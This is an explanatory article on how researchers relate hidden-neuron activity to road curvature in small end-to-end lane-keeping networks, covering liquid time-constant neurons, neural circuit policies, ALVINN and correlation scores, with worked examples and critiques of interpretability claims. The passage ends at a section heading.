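# Relating hidden-neuron activity to the road in end-to-end lane-keeping networks

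## How a camera image becomes a steering command

Lane keeping means steering a car so that it stays in its lane. Traditional automated systems do this in separate stages. One program finds the lane markings in the camera image, another fits a curve through them, and a controller calculates how far to turn the wheel. An end-to-end lane-keeping network replaces these stages with a single neural network that takes in camera images and outputs steering commands. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Engineers set these weights by training the network on recordings of human driving, without programming in what a lane marking looks like. Whatever the network extracts from an image to produce a command exists only as the changing values of its internal units, called hidden neurons.

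An end-to-end lane-keeping network is hard to check because its internal parts aren't labeled. To address this, researchers at TU Wien, MIT and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria have built the controlling part of the network from very few neurons, recorded each one during a drive, and compared the recordings with the shape of the road. When a neuron's activity (its value at each moment) rises and falls with the bends, they take the match as a sign that people can interpret the network. The strength of this evidence depends on what happens between the camera and the steering wheel, and on which of several nearly identical signals is used to represent the road.

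### From pixels to the steering wheel

In *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, Farsang and Grosu (2026) crop each front-camera image to 48 × 160 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so each frame contains 23,040 numbers.

These numbers first pass through convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes how well each patch matches the pattern in the weights. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine those responses into larger shapes. Together, the layers reduce the image to a short list of numbers called features.

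The features then enter a recurrent network, in which a neuron's value depends partly on the network's values a moment earlier. The network therefore retains traces of past frames and can respond to how the scene has been changing. Some lane-keeping policies lack this memory. The controllers in *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation* (Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2020), for example, act on the current image alone. But the hidden neurons that researchers compare with the road are mostly in a recurrent part, which often has only 19 neurons.

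The output is a single number, a curvature: one divided by the radius of the bend that the car should follow, with a sign for left or right, and zero for straight ahead. Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*, prefer curvature to steering angle as the thing to predict because a curvature does not depend on the vehicle. The angle does, and a formula recovers it afterwards:

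$$\alpha = S \arctan(L\,\kappa)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the curvature, $L$ the wheelbase (the distance between the front and rear axles) and $S$ the steering ratio, the number of degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree at the road wheels. A bend with a radius of 100 m has a curvature of $\kappa = 0.01$ per metre. For a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 m and a steering ratio of 15, $L\kappa = 0.028$, the arctangent is 0.028 radians or 1.6 degrees, and the steering wheel turns by about 24 degrees. A van with the same ratio and a wheelbase of 3.5 m would need 30 degrees. The formula assumes that the tyres hardly slip.

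### Learning from a human driver

The training method is imitation learning. A person drives while the car logs camera frames and the curvature that the person steers, and an optimiser then adjusts the weights until the network's output for each frame comes close to the logged value. In the notation of Amini and colleagues, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(s_i;\theta)-a_i\bigr)^2$$

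where $s_i$ is an image, $a_i$ the person's curvature at that moment, $\theta$ the weights and $f(s_i;\theta)$ the network's prediction. Farsang and colleagues train on sequences of 32 frames from summer and winter drives, for 100 passes through the data. They report the average squared error and also a weighted version that counts sharp bends more heavily. The second figure is useful because much ordinary road is nearly straight, and a network that handled bends badly could still have a low average error.

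In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla (2019) reported state-of-the-art results from imitation learning on a simulated benchmark with traffic and clutter, while calling the full range of driving behaviour an unsolved problem. Lane keeping is a much narrower task, but it shares one difficulty, which is that logs of competent driving contain almost no examples of returning to the middle of the lane.

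Farsang and colleagues therefore use guided policy learning, which adds simulated images from positions off the line. *VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. A conventional controller with access to the simulator's exact state computes the correct steering for each displaced position, and the network learns to reproduce that steering from the image alone.

The network's output therefore doesn't always represent the road's curvature, although Farsang and colleagues call the training target "road curvature". If the car is displaced on a straight road, the correct target is a curve that leads back to the middle. Even the ordinary human labels only approximate the road's curvature, since people wander a little. Amini and colleagues describe the same kind of label as the human control command, which seems more accurate.

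### Open loop, closed loop and VISTA

An open-loop test runs the network over images recorded while a human drove. A steering error counts against the network but does not change the next image. In a closed-loop test, the network's steering moves the car, and the car's new position determines the next image. A small error then leads to a slightly unfamiliar view, which can lead to a larger error. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?*, call the step from offline training to closed-loop deployment the open-loop to closed-loop causality gap.

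Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank policies in opposite orders. In VISTA 2.0, Amini and colleagues compared plain imitation with guided policy learning for an ordinary colour camera. On sunny-weather data, imitation's open-loop error was some forty times lower, at 0.51 against 22.44 (in units of $10^{-5}$). In closed loop, however, imitation crashed in 9% of runs, against 0.2% for the guided policy. They explain that open-loop error is measured only near human paths and ignores how errors compound. The imitating policies typically drifted gradually off the road and could not recover. In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) still find newer driving policies that score high in open loop but fail to carry this over to closed loop.

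Closed-loop testing needs images from places the recorded car never went. VISTA, the simulator used in most of the neuron comparisons, makes these images from real recordings. Amini and colleagues (2020) describe each step as follows.

1. The network commands a curvature $\kappa$. The simulator moves the virtual car along an arc of that curvature at speed $v$ for a short time $\Delta t$, so that its heading turns by $v\,\Delta t\,\kappa$.
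2. The simulator finds the recorded frame nearest to the car's new position.
3. A separate network estimates the depth of each pixel in that frame, which turns the flat image into a rough three-dimensional scene.
4. The simulator projects the scene back into a flat image from the virtual car's viewpoint, fills in missing pixels, and passes the result to the network as its next input.

The method produces photographic scenery, which a video-game engine cannot match, but it only works close to the recorded route. The 2020 version covers about 1.5 m to either side and 15 degrees of rotation. This is enough to simulate a car leaving its lane, because a car usually has less than 1 m of free room within the lane.

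Simulator results carry over to real cars reasonably well. Amini and colleagues drove a full-size Lexus on a test track, and with colour cameras and laser scanners the guided policies performed better than the imitating ones, as in simulation. The track results matched the simulator less closely with event cameras, which register only changes in brightness. With these cameras, the guided policies needed fewer interventions than the imitating ones but strayed further from the centre, whereas in the simulator they had strayed less in five of six conditions.

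### Three curvatures

Three signals in such a drive have the same unit and usually nearly the same value:

- the road's curvature, a property of the road whether or not a car is on it;
- the driven path's curvature, the bend of the line that the car actually follows;
- the network's command, the curvature that it puts out.

Two further quantities describe the car's position and direction relative to the lane. Lateral offset is the car's sideways distance from the middle of the lane, and heading error is the angle between the car's direction and the lane's. *Embodied Synaptic Plasticity with Online Reinforcement learning* (2020), a lane-following experiment with simulated spiking neurons, measures performance with the absolute values of both, which removes the distinction between left and right. That distinction matters when relating these quantities to neurons, because left and right errors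 call for opposite steering. VISTA instead measures displacement from the human driver's path and assumes that the human drove approximately in the middle of the lane.

The lane-keeping example in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) provides equations simple enough to follow a drift by hand. It uses a bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel:

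$$y_{k+1} = y_k + v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta_k, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + v\,\Delta t\,\frac{\tan u_k}{l}$$

On a straight road, $y$ is the lateral offset and $\theta$ is the heading error; $u$ is the angle of the front wheel and $l$ is the length of the vehicle. The curvature of the driven path is $\tan(u)/l$, which is in effect the steering formula solved for curvature. In the example, a car 2 m wide drives at 6 m/s in a lane 3.5 m wide, which leaves 0.75 m on each side.

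Suppose the road is straight and a faulty network keeps commanding a slight left curvature of $\kappa = 0.002$ per metre, a radius of 500 m. For the car in the earlier calculation, this takes less than five degrees of steering-wheel angle. The heading error grows in proportion to the distance driven, $\theta \approx \kappa s$, and the lateral offset grows with the square of that distance, $y \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa s^2$. After 27 m, or 4.6 seconds, the car has used up its 0.75 m margin and points about 3 degrees away from the lane. Throughout, the road's curvature was zero, while the commanded curvature and the curvature of the driven path were both 0.002 per metre.

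On ice, the command can match the road while the car's path does not. On a left bend of radius 100 m, the network correctly commands a curvature of 0.010 per metre, but the tyres slip and the car follows only 0.008. It drifts towards the outside of the bend and leaves its lane after the same 27 m. A mismatch between the command and the road is not always a fault. If a car is 0.5 m too far left on a straight road, a good network steers it right and then left again to bring it back.

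| Situation (left is positive) | Road | Command | Driven path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred in a 100 m left bend | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Straight road, faulty pull to the left | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 100 m left bend on ice | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Straight road, returning from the left | 0 | −0.002, then 0.002 | −0.002, then 0.002 |

In the first row, a neuron whose activity follows the road and one whose activity follows the steering command give identical traces. A recording of competent driving consists almost entirely of first-row cases, so it is of little use for telling the two apart. The third row cannot occur under VISTA's 2020 update rule, because the virtual car follows the commanded arc exactly.

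The literature does not always distinguish the signals. Farsang and Grosu correlate each neuron with the network's own sequence of predictions, but report the result as a correlation with the road's trajectory. They justify this by saying that the two align, which is true in good driving.

### The neurons

The networks in these comparisons have neurons whose values change continuously in time, according to a differential equation. The older kind is the continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CT-RNN. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, write it as

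$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{x}{\tau} + f(x, I)$$

The left side is the rate at which the activity $x$ changes. The term $-x/\tau$ is a leak that pulls the activity back towards zero with time constant $\tau$, so without input the activity falls to 37% of its starting value after $\tau$ seconds. The function $f$ is the drive from outside the neuron. It weights the current input $I$ (here, the image features) and the activities of the other neurons, adds them, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear curve. After training, $\tau$ is constant and does not change with the shape of the road.

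Hasani and colleagues changed one thing. In their liquid time-constant network, or LTC, the drive is multiplied by the distance between the activity and a learned level $A$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{x}{\tau} + f(x, I)\,(A - x) = -\left[\frac{1}{\tau} + f(x, I)\right]x + f(x, I)\,A$$

In the form on the right, $f$ appears twice. The last term pushes the activity towards $A$, and the bracket shows that the same $f$ also speeds up the leak. The effective time constant becomes

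$$\tau_{\text{sys}} = \frac{\tau}{1 + \tau f(x, I)}$$

and so varies with the input. With $\tau = 1$ second and no drive, the neuron has a time constant of one second. If an image feature raises $f$ to 4 per second, the time constant drops to 0.2 seconds and the activity heads for 0.8 of $A$. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes the benefit as rapid response when something changes and slow integration while the input is stable.

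Hasani and colleagues also prove that the time constant never exceeds $\tau$ or falls below a lower bound set by the incoming weights. However large the input becomes, the activity stays between the lowest and highest values among zero and the levels $A$. A computer cannot run the equation continuously, so a solver advances it in small steps between frames. The resulting series of values is the neuron's recording.

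Both equations have a counterpart in biology, which explains some of the vocabulary. Farsang and colleagues derive the CT-RNN from electrical synapses, where the current between two cells is proportional to the difference in their voltages, and the LTC from chemical synapses, where the sending cell releases a transmitter that opens channels in the receiving cell. In the chemical case each connection contributes

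$$g_{ji}\,S(a_{ji}\,y_j + b_{ji})\,(e_{ji} - x_i)$$

to the rate of change of neuron $i$. Here $y_j$ is the activity of the sending neuron, $S$ an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 that gives the probability of open channels, $g_{ji}$ the maximum strength of the connection, and $e_{ji}$ the level towards which it pulls; $a_{ji}$ and $b_{ji}$ set the slope and position of the curve. The product $g_{ji}S$ plays the part of $f$, and $e_{ji}$ that of $A$. A later type, the liquid-resistance liquid-capacitance network (LRC), multiplies the whole rate of change by a second input-dependent factor.

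### The wiring

How the neurons connect is a separate choice from the equation that each of them follows. In an all-to-all network every neuron receives every feature and the activity of every other neuron. A neural circuit policy, or NCP, has a sparse wiring in four layers, modelled on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*:

- sensory neurons hold the features from the convolutional layers;
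- interneurons receive and combine the sensory values;
- command neurons connect to one another in loops and so hold the network's state;
- motor neurons give the output, and lane keeping needs only one.

*Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) states that the worm's own wiring is close to 90% sparse, and that the loops run between interneurons and command neurons, while connections elsewhere only go forward.

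The usual NCP for lane keeping has 19 neurons: 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and 1 motor neuron. The sensory neurons are not counted because their values come straight from the convolutional layers. In the comparison by Farsang and colleagues, this wiring has 444 connections, while an all-to-all network of 19 neurons has 1,577. Lechner, Hasani, Amini and colleagues made the design known in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), where they steered a real car with 19 neurons and 253 connections. The activity traces of 19 neurons fit on one page, so a person can look at every neuron in the controller, though not at the convolutional layers in front of it.

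### Why look inside at all

A closed-loop test shows whether the car stayed on the road, but not which part of the image the steering depended on. A network can depend on the wrong part, as Amini and colleagues found with event cameras. An event camera's image consists of motion, much of it caused by the car's own turning, so a network can infer the human's steering from how the scene shifts, without using the road. Their network had a low open-loop error at night, 0.26 in the same units as before. In closed loop, where the motion reflects the network's own last command, it crashed in 83% of night runs. They fixed this by inserting random steering movements during training, so that the network could no longer infer the human's steering from the motion.

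That fault came to light because the cars crashed. Test drives would not reveal a dependence that does no harm on the test roads. Farsang and colleagues ran an all-to-all LTC network 125 times in each season and saw no crashes, either without added noise or with moderate noise in the images. (If the runs are independent, 125 without a crash are still consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 2.4% per run, at 95% confidence.) Yet the network's saliency maps, which mark the pixels with the most influence on it, highlighted areas away from the road that have no bearing on steering. The NCP version of the same network also had no crashes in these tests, and its maps kept to the road and its edges. The crash records differed only when the researchers doubled the variance of the noise. The all-to-all network then crashed in 18% of summer runs and the NCP in 11%.

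Saliency maps show which parts of the image influenced the steering command, but not what the network computed from them. The network could use a highlighted road edge to estimate the bend ahead, the car's offset, or both. Because the hidden neurons lie between those pixels and the command, Farsang and colleagues also plot each neuron's activity as a colour along the car's path, seen from above, and check whether it changes between the straights and the turns.

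## Inspecting the neurons of single trained networks

Plotting a neuron's activity along the path is a way of guessing what the neuron does. Dean Pomerleau made similar guesses in the late 1980s at Carnegie Mellon University, where he trained a small neural network to steer a converted Chevy van. In *ALVINN* (1989), he reported what the network's hidden neurons had learned to detect, which he worked out from their weights without recording their activity during a drive.

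### ALVINN's hidden neurons as pictures

The network, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), had 1,217 inputs, 29 hidden neurons and 46 outputs. The inputs were the pixels of a 30 × 32 camera image, the pixels of an 8 × 32 image from a laser range finder, and one value for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous frame. Forty-five outputs represented turns from sharp left to sharp right, and the van took the turn with the highest output. The last output updated the brightness value.

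Pomerleau trained ALVINN on 1,200 artificial road images. The correct turn for each image was the curvature that would bring the van to the middle of the road 7 m ahead, so it depended on the van's position as well as the road's bend, as the targets in guided policy learning do. The trained network drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400 m path through a wooded part of the campus.

ALVINN had about 36,600 connections, far more than the 253 in the 19-neuron controller of 2020, but its hidden neurons were easier to relate to the image. It had only one hidden layer between the pixels and the steering outputs, so each hidden neuron had one weight for each pixel. Pomerleau drew these weights in the layout of the image, with white for positive weights and black for negative ones. A white patch marks where a bright pixel raises the neuron's activity, so the drawing resembles the scene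 that excites the neuron most. A separate strip shows the neuron's weights to the steering outputs.

One neuron came from a network trained only on roads of a fixed width. Its camera weights formed two light roads, one slightly left of centre and one slightly right, and its output weights favoured both a slight left turn and a slight right turn. The range-finder weights were consistent with this pattern, since obstacles at the sides excited the neuron and obstacles in the middle, where the road should be, inhibited it. This neuron alone cannot determine which way to steer, so the choice must depend on other neurons. In networks of this kind, filters for one to three road positions were the most common type of hidden neuron.

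When Pomerleau varied the width of the training roads, the hidden neurons developed differently. A typical one detected only the left edge of the road. It supported a wide range of turns because the correct turn for a given left edge depends on the road's width. Pomerleau inferred that it worked together with neurons that detected the right edge. The architecture was the same in both cases, so a neuron's role depended on the roads in the training set.

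A sensible-looking pattern of weights did not necessarily matter for the driving. When Pomerleau replaced the range-finder image with a constant, obstacle-free one, the van drove no worse as far as he could tell.

In *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) became more cautious about weight diagrams, concluding that they give only a rough account of what a hidden neuron does. One neuron looked like a detector for a road on the left, but it also had negative weights in the middle of that road, so it was partly detecting edges. It also responded weakly to a road right of centre. In another neuron, he could not explain a column of large weights at the far right of the image.

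### Moving the road in front of the network

He therefore adapted a procedure from neuroscience, in which experimenters present an animal with many images and note which ones make a cell respond. His version, hidden unit sensitivity analysis, has three steps:

1. Present road images at many positions $p$ and orientations $\phi$, and record the hidden neuron's activity $a$, which lies between −1 and 1, for each image.
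2. For each image, find the steering output that ought to win, and look up the weight $w$ from the hidden neuron to that output.
3. Multiply the activity by the weight:

$$c(p,\phi) = a(p,\phi)\; w_{\text{correct}}(p,\phi)$$

The product $c$ is the neuron's contribution towards the correct steering command. Pomerleau and Touretzky (1993) later devoted a separate paper to the method, *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis*.

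One neuron seemed, from both its weights and its activity, to detect roads on the left. Multiplying the activity by the weights showed that it also helped the van to drive straight, which was not obvious from either alone. On roads where the van should go straight, the neuron's activity and its weight to the straight-ahead outputs were both negative, so their product was positive. For example, an activity of −0.8 and a weight of −0.5 add 0.4 to an output.

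The plots of these quantities had diagonal ridges and valleys, because a straight-ahead road on the left of the image requires the same steering as a centred road heading left. Pomerleau could separate the road's position from its orientation because he chose the images, whereas in a recording of good driving neither varies much by itself.

Pomerleau's most useful example for the later studies is a network with only four hidden neurons. Neurons 1 and 3 raised the correct output, while neurons 2 and 4 lowered it at almost every road position, which looked like a fault. Neuron 2's activity did little to explain this, since a wide range of roads excited it. Pomerleau then calculated the neurons' contributions to a wrong output, 15 places away from the correct one in a row of 30. Neurons 2 and 4 were crucial for suppressing this wrong output, particularly on shallow turns. Someone who only compared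 neuron 2's activity with the road would probably have found a loose match and learned nothing about its function.

Pomerleau also deliberately trained two flawed networks, one on straight roads and right turns but no left turns, and the other on straight roads only. He found it hard to tell from the weight diagrams that anything was wrong with either, but the faults were plain when he moved the road across the image. On roads that needed a left turn, the network trained without left turns strongly inhibited the correct output. The network trained only on straight roads failed on sharp bends in both directions.

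In the newer lane-keeping networks, the recurrent neurons receive features instead of pixels, so their weights do not form a picture of the road. The researchers who built these networks have mostly studied the neurons' activity rather than their weights.

### A worm's reflex circuit parks a rover

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?*, began with a circuit that biologists had already mapped in the worm *C. elegans*. The circuit moves the worm forward or backward when someone taps its dish. Touch neurons pass the signal to interneurons, and two competing command neurons control the response, with AVB driving the worm forward and AVA driving it backward. The researchers modelled this tap-withdrawal circuit with 11 neurons and 28 synapses, keeping the wiring and changing only the properties of the neurons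 and synapses.

The researchers trained the circuit by random search, in which a program changes the parameters at random, tests them on a simulated rover, and keeps the change if the rover does better. The rover had to drive forward, turn left, drive forward, turn right, drive forward again and stop. It had to reach a series of checkpoints by set deadlines, and lost reward in proportion to its distance from each. Training converged in fewer than 5,000 iterations. The researchers then loaded the circuit onto a real Pioneer AT-3 robot and judged its parking reasonable.

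The circuit received a start signal, the rover's two position coordinates and its heading, but no camera images. Its outputs were forward speed and turning speed.

Hasani and colleagues coloured the parking path by each neuron's activity, with lighter colours for higher values. AVA was highly active during the right turn, and AVB during the left turn, along with LFT, the motor neuron that turns the rover left.

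Much of this match follows from the wiring. The researchers had connected AVA to the motor neurons for turning right and going forward, and AVB to those for turning left and going forward, before training set the connection strengths. AVA's activity during right turns is therefore unsurprising.

The path is a weak test too, because it has one left turn and one right turn, always in the same order. Each point on the path has a particular position, heading and time since the start, so a neuron that is active in the right turn could be responding to any of these. A mirrored path, with the right turn first, would have helped to separate them.

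### From two activities to a histogram of angles

The colour maps are a matter of judgement, so Hasani and colleagues added a numerical rule, which they call Definition 1. It compares a neuron with a motor neuron in the following way:

1. Take the two activities at every time step of the run, and plot each pair as a point, with the neuron's activity $x_t$ across and the motor neuron's activity $m_t$ up.
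2. Calculate the slope of the line from each point to the next.
3. Turn each slope into an angle between −90 and 90 degrees:

$$\omega_t = \arctan\!\left(\frac{m_{t+1}-m_t}{x_{t+1}-x_t}\right)$$

4. Make a histogram of the angles and count how many are positive ($P$) and how many are negative ($N$).

The angle is positive if both activities rose or both fell during that step, and negative if one rose while the other fell. Under Definition 1, the neuron's contribution is positive if $P$ is more than half of $N$, and negative if $N$ is more than half of $P$. Otherwise the neuron is switching, meaning it moves with the motor neuron in some phases of the drive and against it in others.

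The rule does not work as printed. If 60 angles are positive and 40 are negative, the contribution is positive because 60 is more than half of 40, but it is also negative because 40 is more than half of 60. At least one of the two conditions holds unless both counts are zero, so no neuron can be labelled as switching. Since the researchers give two neurons that label, they presumably used a stricter threshold. Perhaps the larger count has to be at least twice the smaller, in which case 60 against 40 would count as switching and 80 against 20 as positive.

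These are the labels that they report for RGT, the motor neuron that turns the rover right:

| Neuron | Place in the circuit | Label relative to RGT |
|---|---|---|
| AVM | sensory | positive |
| AVD | interneuron | positive |
| AVA | command neuron for right turns and forward motion | positive |
| PVD | sensory | negative |
| PLM | sensory | negative |
| PVC | interneuron | negative |
| DVA | absent from their written list of the circuit's parts | switching |
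| AVB | command neuron for left turns and forward motion | switching |

AVB's label is plausible because the neuron also drives forward motion, so it could be active at times unrelated to left turns. But even with a repaired threshold, the switching label is ambiguous because the histogram discards the order of the steps. A neuron that moves with RGT for the first half of the drive and against it for the second produces roughly equal counts, but so does a neuron whose activity is unrelated to RGT. Hasani and colleagues write that one can determine the distinct periods in which a neuron with this label switches, but doing so requires the time course, which the histogram does not contain.

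Delay causes a similar problem. If the two activities are smooth waves and the motor neuron lags by a quarter of a cycle, they move in the same direction exactly half the time. A neuron could therefore drive the motor neuron directly, with some delay, and still be labelled as switching. The angles also don't reflect the size of the joint movement, so a small fluctuation on a straight stretch counts as much as a large swing in a bend.

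"Contribution" is too strong a word for what the method measures. An earlier version of the work, *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (Lechner, Hasani and Grosu, 2018), fed the rover's x coordinate to PVD, its y coordinate to PLM and the start signal to AVM. If the later version kept this assignment, two of the three neurons with a negative label carried only the rover's position. A coordinate that grows steadily while RGT's activity falls will get a negative label, whether or not it affects RGT.

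### Test signals for LSTM cells

The same group also developed response characterisation, a method that does not depend on what happens during a particular drive. Hasani (2020) describes it in his doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*. He and his colleagues had presented it at a conference in 2019 for long short-term memory (LSTM) networks. An LSTM network is a common type of recurrent network whose units, called cells, have learned gates that control how much of the past each cell keeps.

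Engineers characterise a system's response by feeding it a standard signal, such as a sudden step, and measuring how it reacts, for instance how quickly its output rises or how long it takes to settle. Hasani does this with individual cells. He uses the results to pick out cells with informative behaviour and to examine how the mix of behaviours changes with network size. He also switches cells off (ablation) to relate their properties to the network's accuracy. He ran the tests on several standard sequence datasets.

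This method has an advantage over the rover plots because the experimenter chooses the signal that every cell receives, much as Pomerleau chose the roads shown to ALVINN. It also describes a whole population of cells instead of a few striking ones. For lane keeping, however, a step response is only indirect evidence of what a cell tracks. A cell that takes three seconds to settle is unlikely to track a bend that the car passes in one second, but a fast cell may be tracking the bend, the car's offset or a shadow on the road.

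### Nineteen neurons in a real car

*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* made these inspections widely known. Its 19-neuron neural circuit policy (NCP) receives 32 features from the convolutional layers. The team compared the NCP with an ordinary convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and a CT-RNN, first on recordings and then in a car.

The recordings came from public roads. For the open-loop test, the researchers divided the data into ten parts and trained each type of network ten times, each time holding back a different part for the test (ten-fold cross-testing). According to Synced (2020), the NCP's errors were comparable to those of the other networks, although its control part was 970 times sparser than the LSTM's and 241 times sparser than the CT-RNN's.

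The car test took place on a private track with no lane markings and narrower roads than usual. None of the networks trained on public roads drove well there, so the team recorded a human driver on the track and trained new networks on those recordings alone, according to its notes on reproducing *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*. The researchers then chose by hand which stage of training to use for each network. They looked for a low error on held-out data, but preferred an earlier stage to a later one with a slightly lower error because they expected the earlier one to generalise better.

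They drove with each network under normal conditions and with noise of variance 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the camera images. They counted crashes and measured how much the noise changed each network's saliency maps. The LSTM had done best on the recordings but failed to drive properly under disturbance, so open-loop and closed-loop tests again disagreed. The team reports that the NCP was more robust than the much larger networks.

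After the drives, the researchers extracted the camera images and GPS positions from the car's logs, ran the images through the network again, and plotted the neurons' recalculated activity on a map of the road. This is reasonable if the replay keeps the original timing, because the images and the starting state then determine everything that follows in the network. For the NCP, they made a second set of maps in which the colour represents each neuron's changing time constant instead of its activity.

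Another figure plots each cell's activity against the network's output for 13 NCP cells and 64 LSTM cells. Points are coloured by steering angle, with yellow for sharper left turns and blue for sharper right turns. The team presents the NCP's curves as more concise. But the figure compares the neurons with the steering command, not with the road's curvature. A cell that follows the output closely may be a late step in producing the command, and its curve would look just as clean if the network were steering the car off the road.

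### "Every single cell"

Ramin Hasani made stronger claims in publicity for the study. In *New deep learning models*, a press release from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, he named interpretability and robustness as the model's two major advantages. AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) quotes him as saying that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". He added that this degree of interpretability is impossible for larger deep learning models.

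The activity maps cover every cell of the controller, but the claim about "any driving decision" is harder to defend because the maps cover drives on one track without lane markings. A neuron that is quiet on that track may be important on a motorway or when the car has to recover from an unusual position.

The main difficulty is determining a neuron's role from maps of its activity or time constant. An activity map shows where on the road a neuron was active, and a time-constant map shows where it could react quickly. Neither measures how the steering would have changed if the neuron had behaved differently. ALVINN's neuron 2 was active over a wide range of roads, and only its effect on the wrong outputs explained why it was needed. An NCP neuron could have a similar function that a map of its activity would not reveal. Identifying a neuron's role in a particular decision would require changing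 its value at that moment and measuring the change in the steering command.

The comparison with larger models also shows less than it seems to. Thirteen curves are easier to take in than 64, whatever the networks are doing. Pomerleau found roles for hidden neurons in a network with more than a hundred times as many connections as the NCP, because ALVINN had only one hidden layer and he could present it with any road he liked. How easily neurons can be interpreted therefore depends on the kind of experiment the network allows as well as on the number of neurons.

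### How many networks would look the same

Inspection is a good way to produce hypotheses. Without the colour map, nobody would have had a reason to ask whether AVA controls the rover's right turns, a question precise enough to test. But each map describes a single trained network. If the only network inspected has a right-turn neuron, the share of similar networks with such a neuron could be as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. If ten networks were inspected and all had one, that lower bound would rise to 74%.

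Both projects trained enough networks to make such a count possible. Hasani and colleagues repeated the rover training ten times to draw their learning curves, but their activity maps show one circuit. In the car study, ten-fold cross-testing produced ten trained NCPs, but the activity maps come from the network that drove the car. Pomerleau described some types of neuron as the most common but gave no numbers, and he found different types when he changed the training roads.

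Counting would be easiest for the worm circuit, because AVA has the same name and connections in every run and one could check whether it is active in the right turn each time. In most other networks, the neurons within a layer are interchangeable before training starts. The neuron that follows left bends may be number 7 in one trained network and number 12 in the next, or two neurons may follow them jointly. To compare many networks, researchers need a measure that does not depend on which neuron has which function.

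## How the correlation between a neuron and the road is computed

The correlation score gives a whole network one number between 0 and 1, regardless of which neuron does what. Farsang and colleagues used it in their 2024 comparison of electrical and chemical synapses, and Farsang and Grosu used it again in 2026. It also appears in *Liquid Resistance Liquid Capacitance Networks* (Farsang, Neubauer and Grosu, 2024), which introduced the LRC.

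The calculation has four steps:

1. Let the network steer the simulated car, and record every neuron's activity at each time step.
2. Correlate each neuron's recording with a reference signal that represents the road.
3. Take the absolute value of each correlation.
4. Average these values over the neurons.

None of the three papers prints a formula for the second step, which they call cross-correlation. The usual formula that gives absolute values between 0 and 1 is Pearson's correlation coefficient. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026) writes it out for a small racing network that steers by distance measurements instead of camera images. For neuron $i$ with activity $x_{i,t}$ and a reference $r_t$, over $T$ time steps, it is

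$$\rho_i=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_{i,t}-\bar x_i)(r_t-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_{i,t}-\bar x_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t-\bar r)^2}}$$

and the correlation score of a network with $N$ neurons is

$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\rho_i|$$

The bars denote averages over the drive. The numerator is positive if the neuron tends to be above its own average when the reference is above its average. The denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. The correlation is exactly −1 or 1 only if the neuron's activity is an exact linear function of the reference. It does not depend on how widely the activity varies, so a neuron that moves between 0.50 and 0.51 can have the same correlation as one that moves between −1 and 1.

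### Two neurons over six time steps

Suppose the car drives along a straight, through a left bend of radius 100 m, along another straight and into a right bend of the same radius. The table gives curvature per kilometre, so 0.010 per metre becomes 10.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference curvature | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Neuron A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
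| Neuron B | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The reference averages 0 and neuron A averages 0.5, so A's deviations from its average are 0, −0.4, −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.4. Multiplying each by the reference and adding the products gives −14. The squared deviations add up to 0.5 for the neuron and 400 for the reference, so

$$\rho_A=\frac{-14}{\sqrt{0.5\times 400}}=-0.99$$

Neuron B averages 0. Its products add up to 10 and its squares to 1, so $\rho_B = 10/\sqrt{1\times 400} = 0.5$. The score of this two-neuron network is $(0.99+0.50)/2$, or about 0.745.

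Without the absolute value, the average would be about −0.245, although A follows the road almost perfectly. Farsang and Grosu take the absolute value to give equal importance to positive correlations, which they call excitatory, and negative ones, which they call inhibitory. Those terms normally describe a neuron's effect on the next neuron, which a correlation with the road does not measure. Treating both signs equally is still sound, because a negative weight later in the network can reverse the sign.

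Taking absolute values before averaging correlations can change the result considerably. In the first hidden layer of the racing network, one neuron specialises in left turns and correlates with steering at 0.94, while another specialises in right turns and correlates at −0.77. The absolute values average 0.86, but the signed values average only 0.08 because they nearly cancel.

### Which signal represents the road

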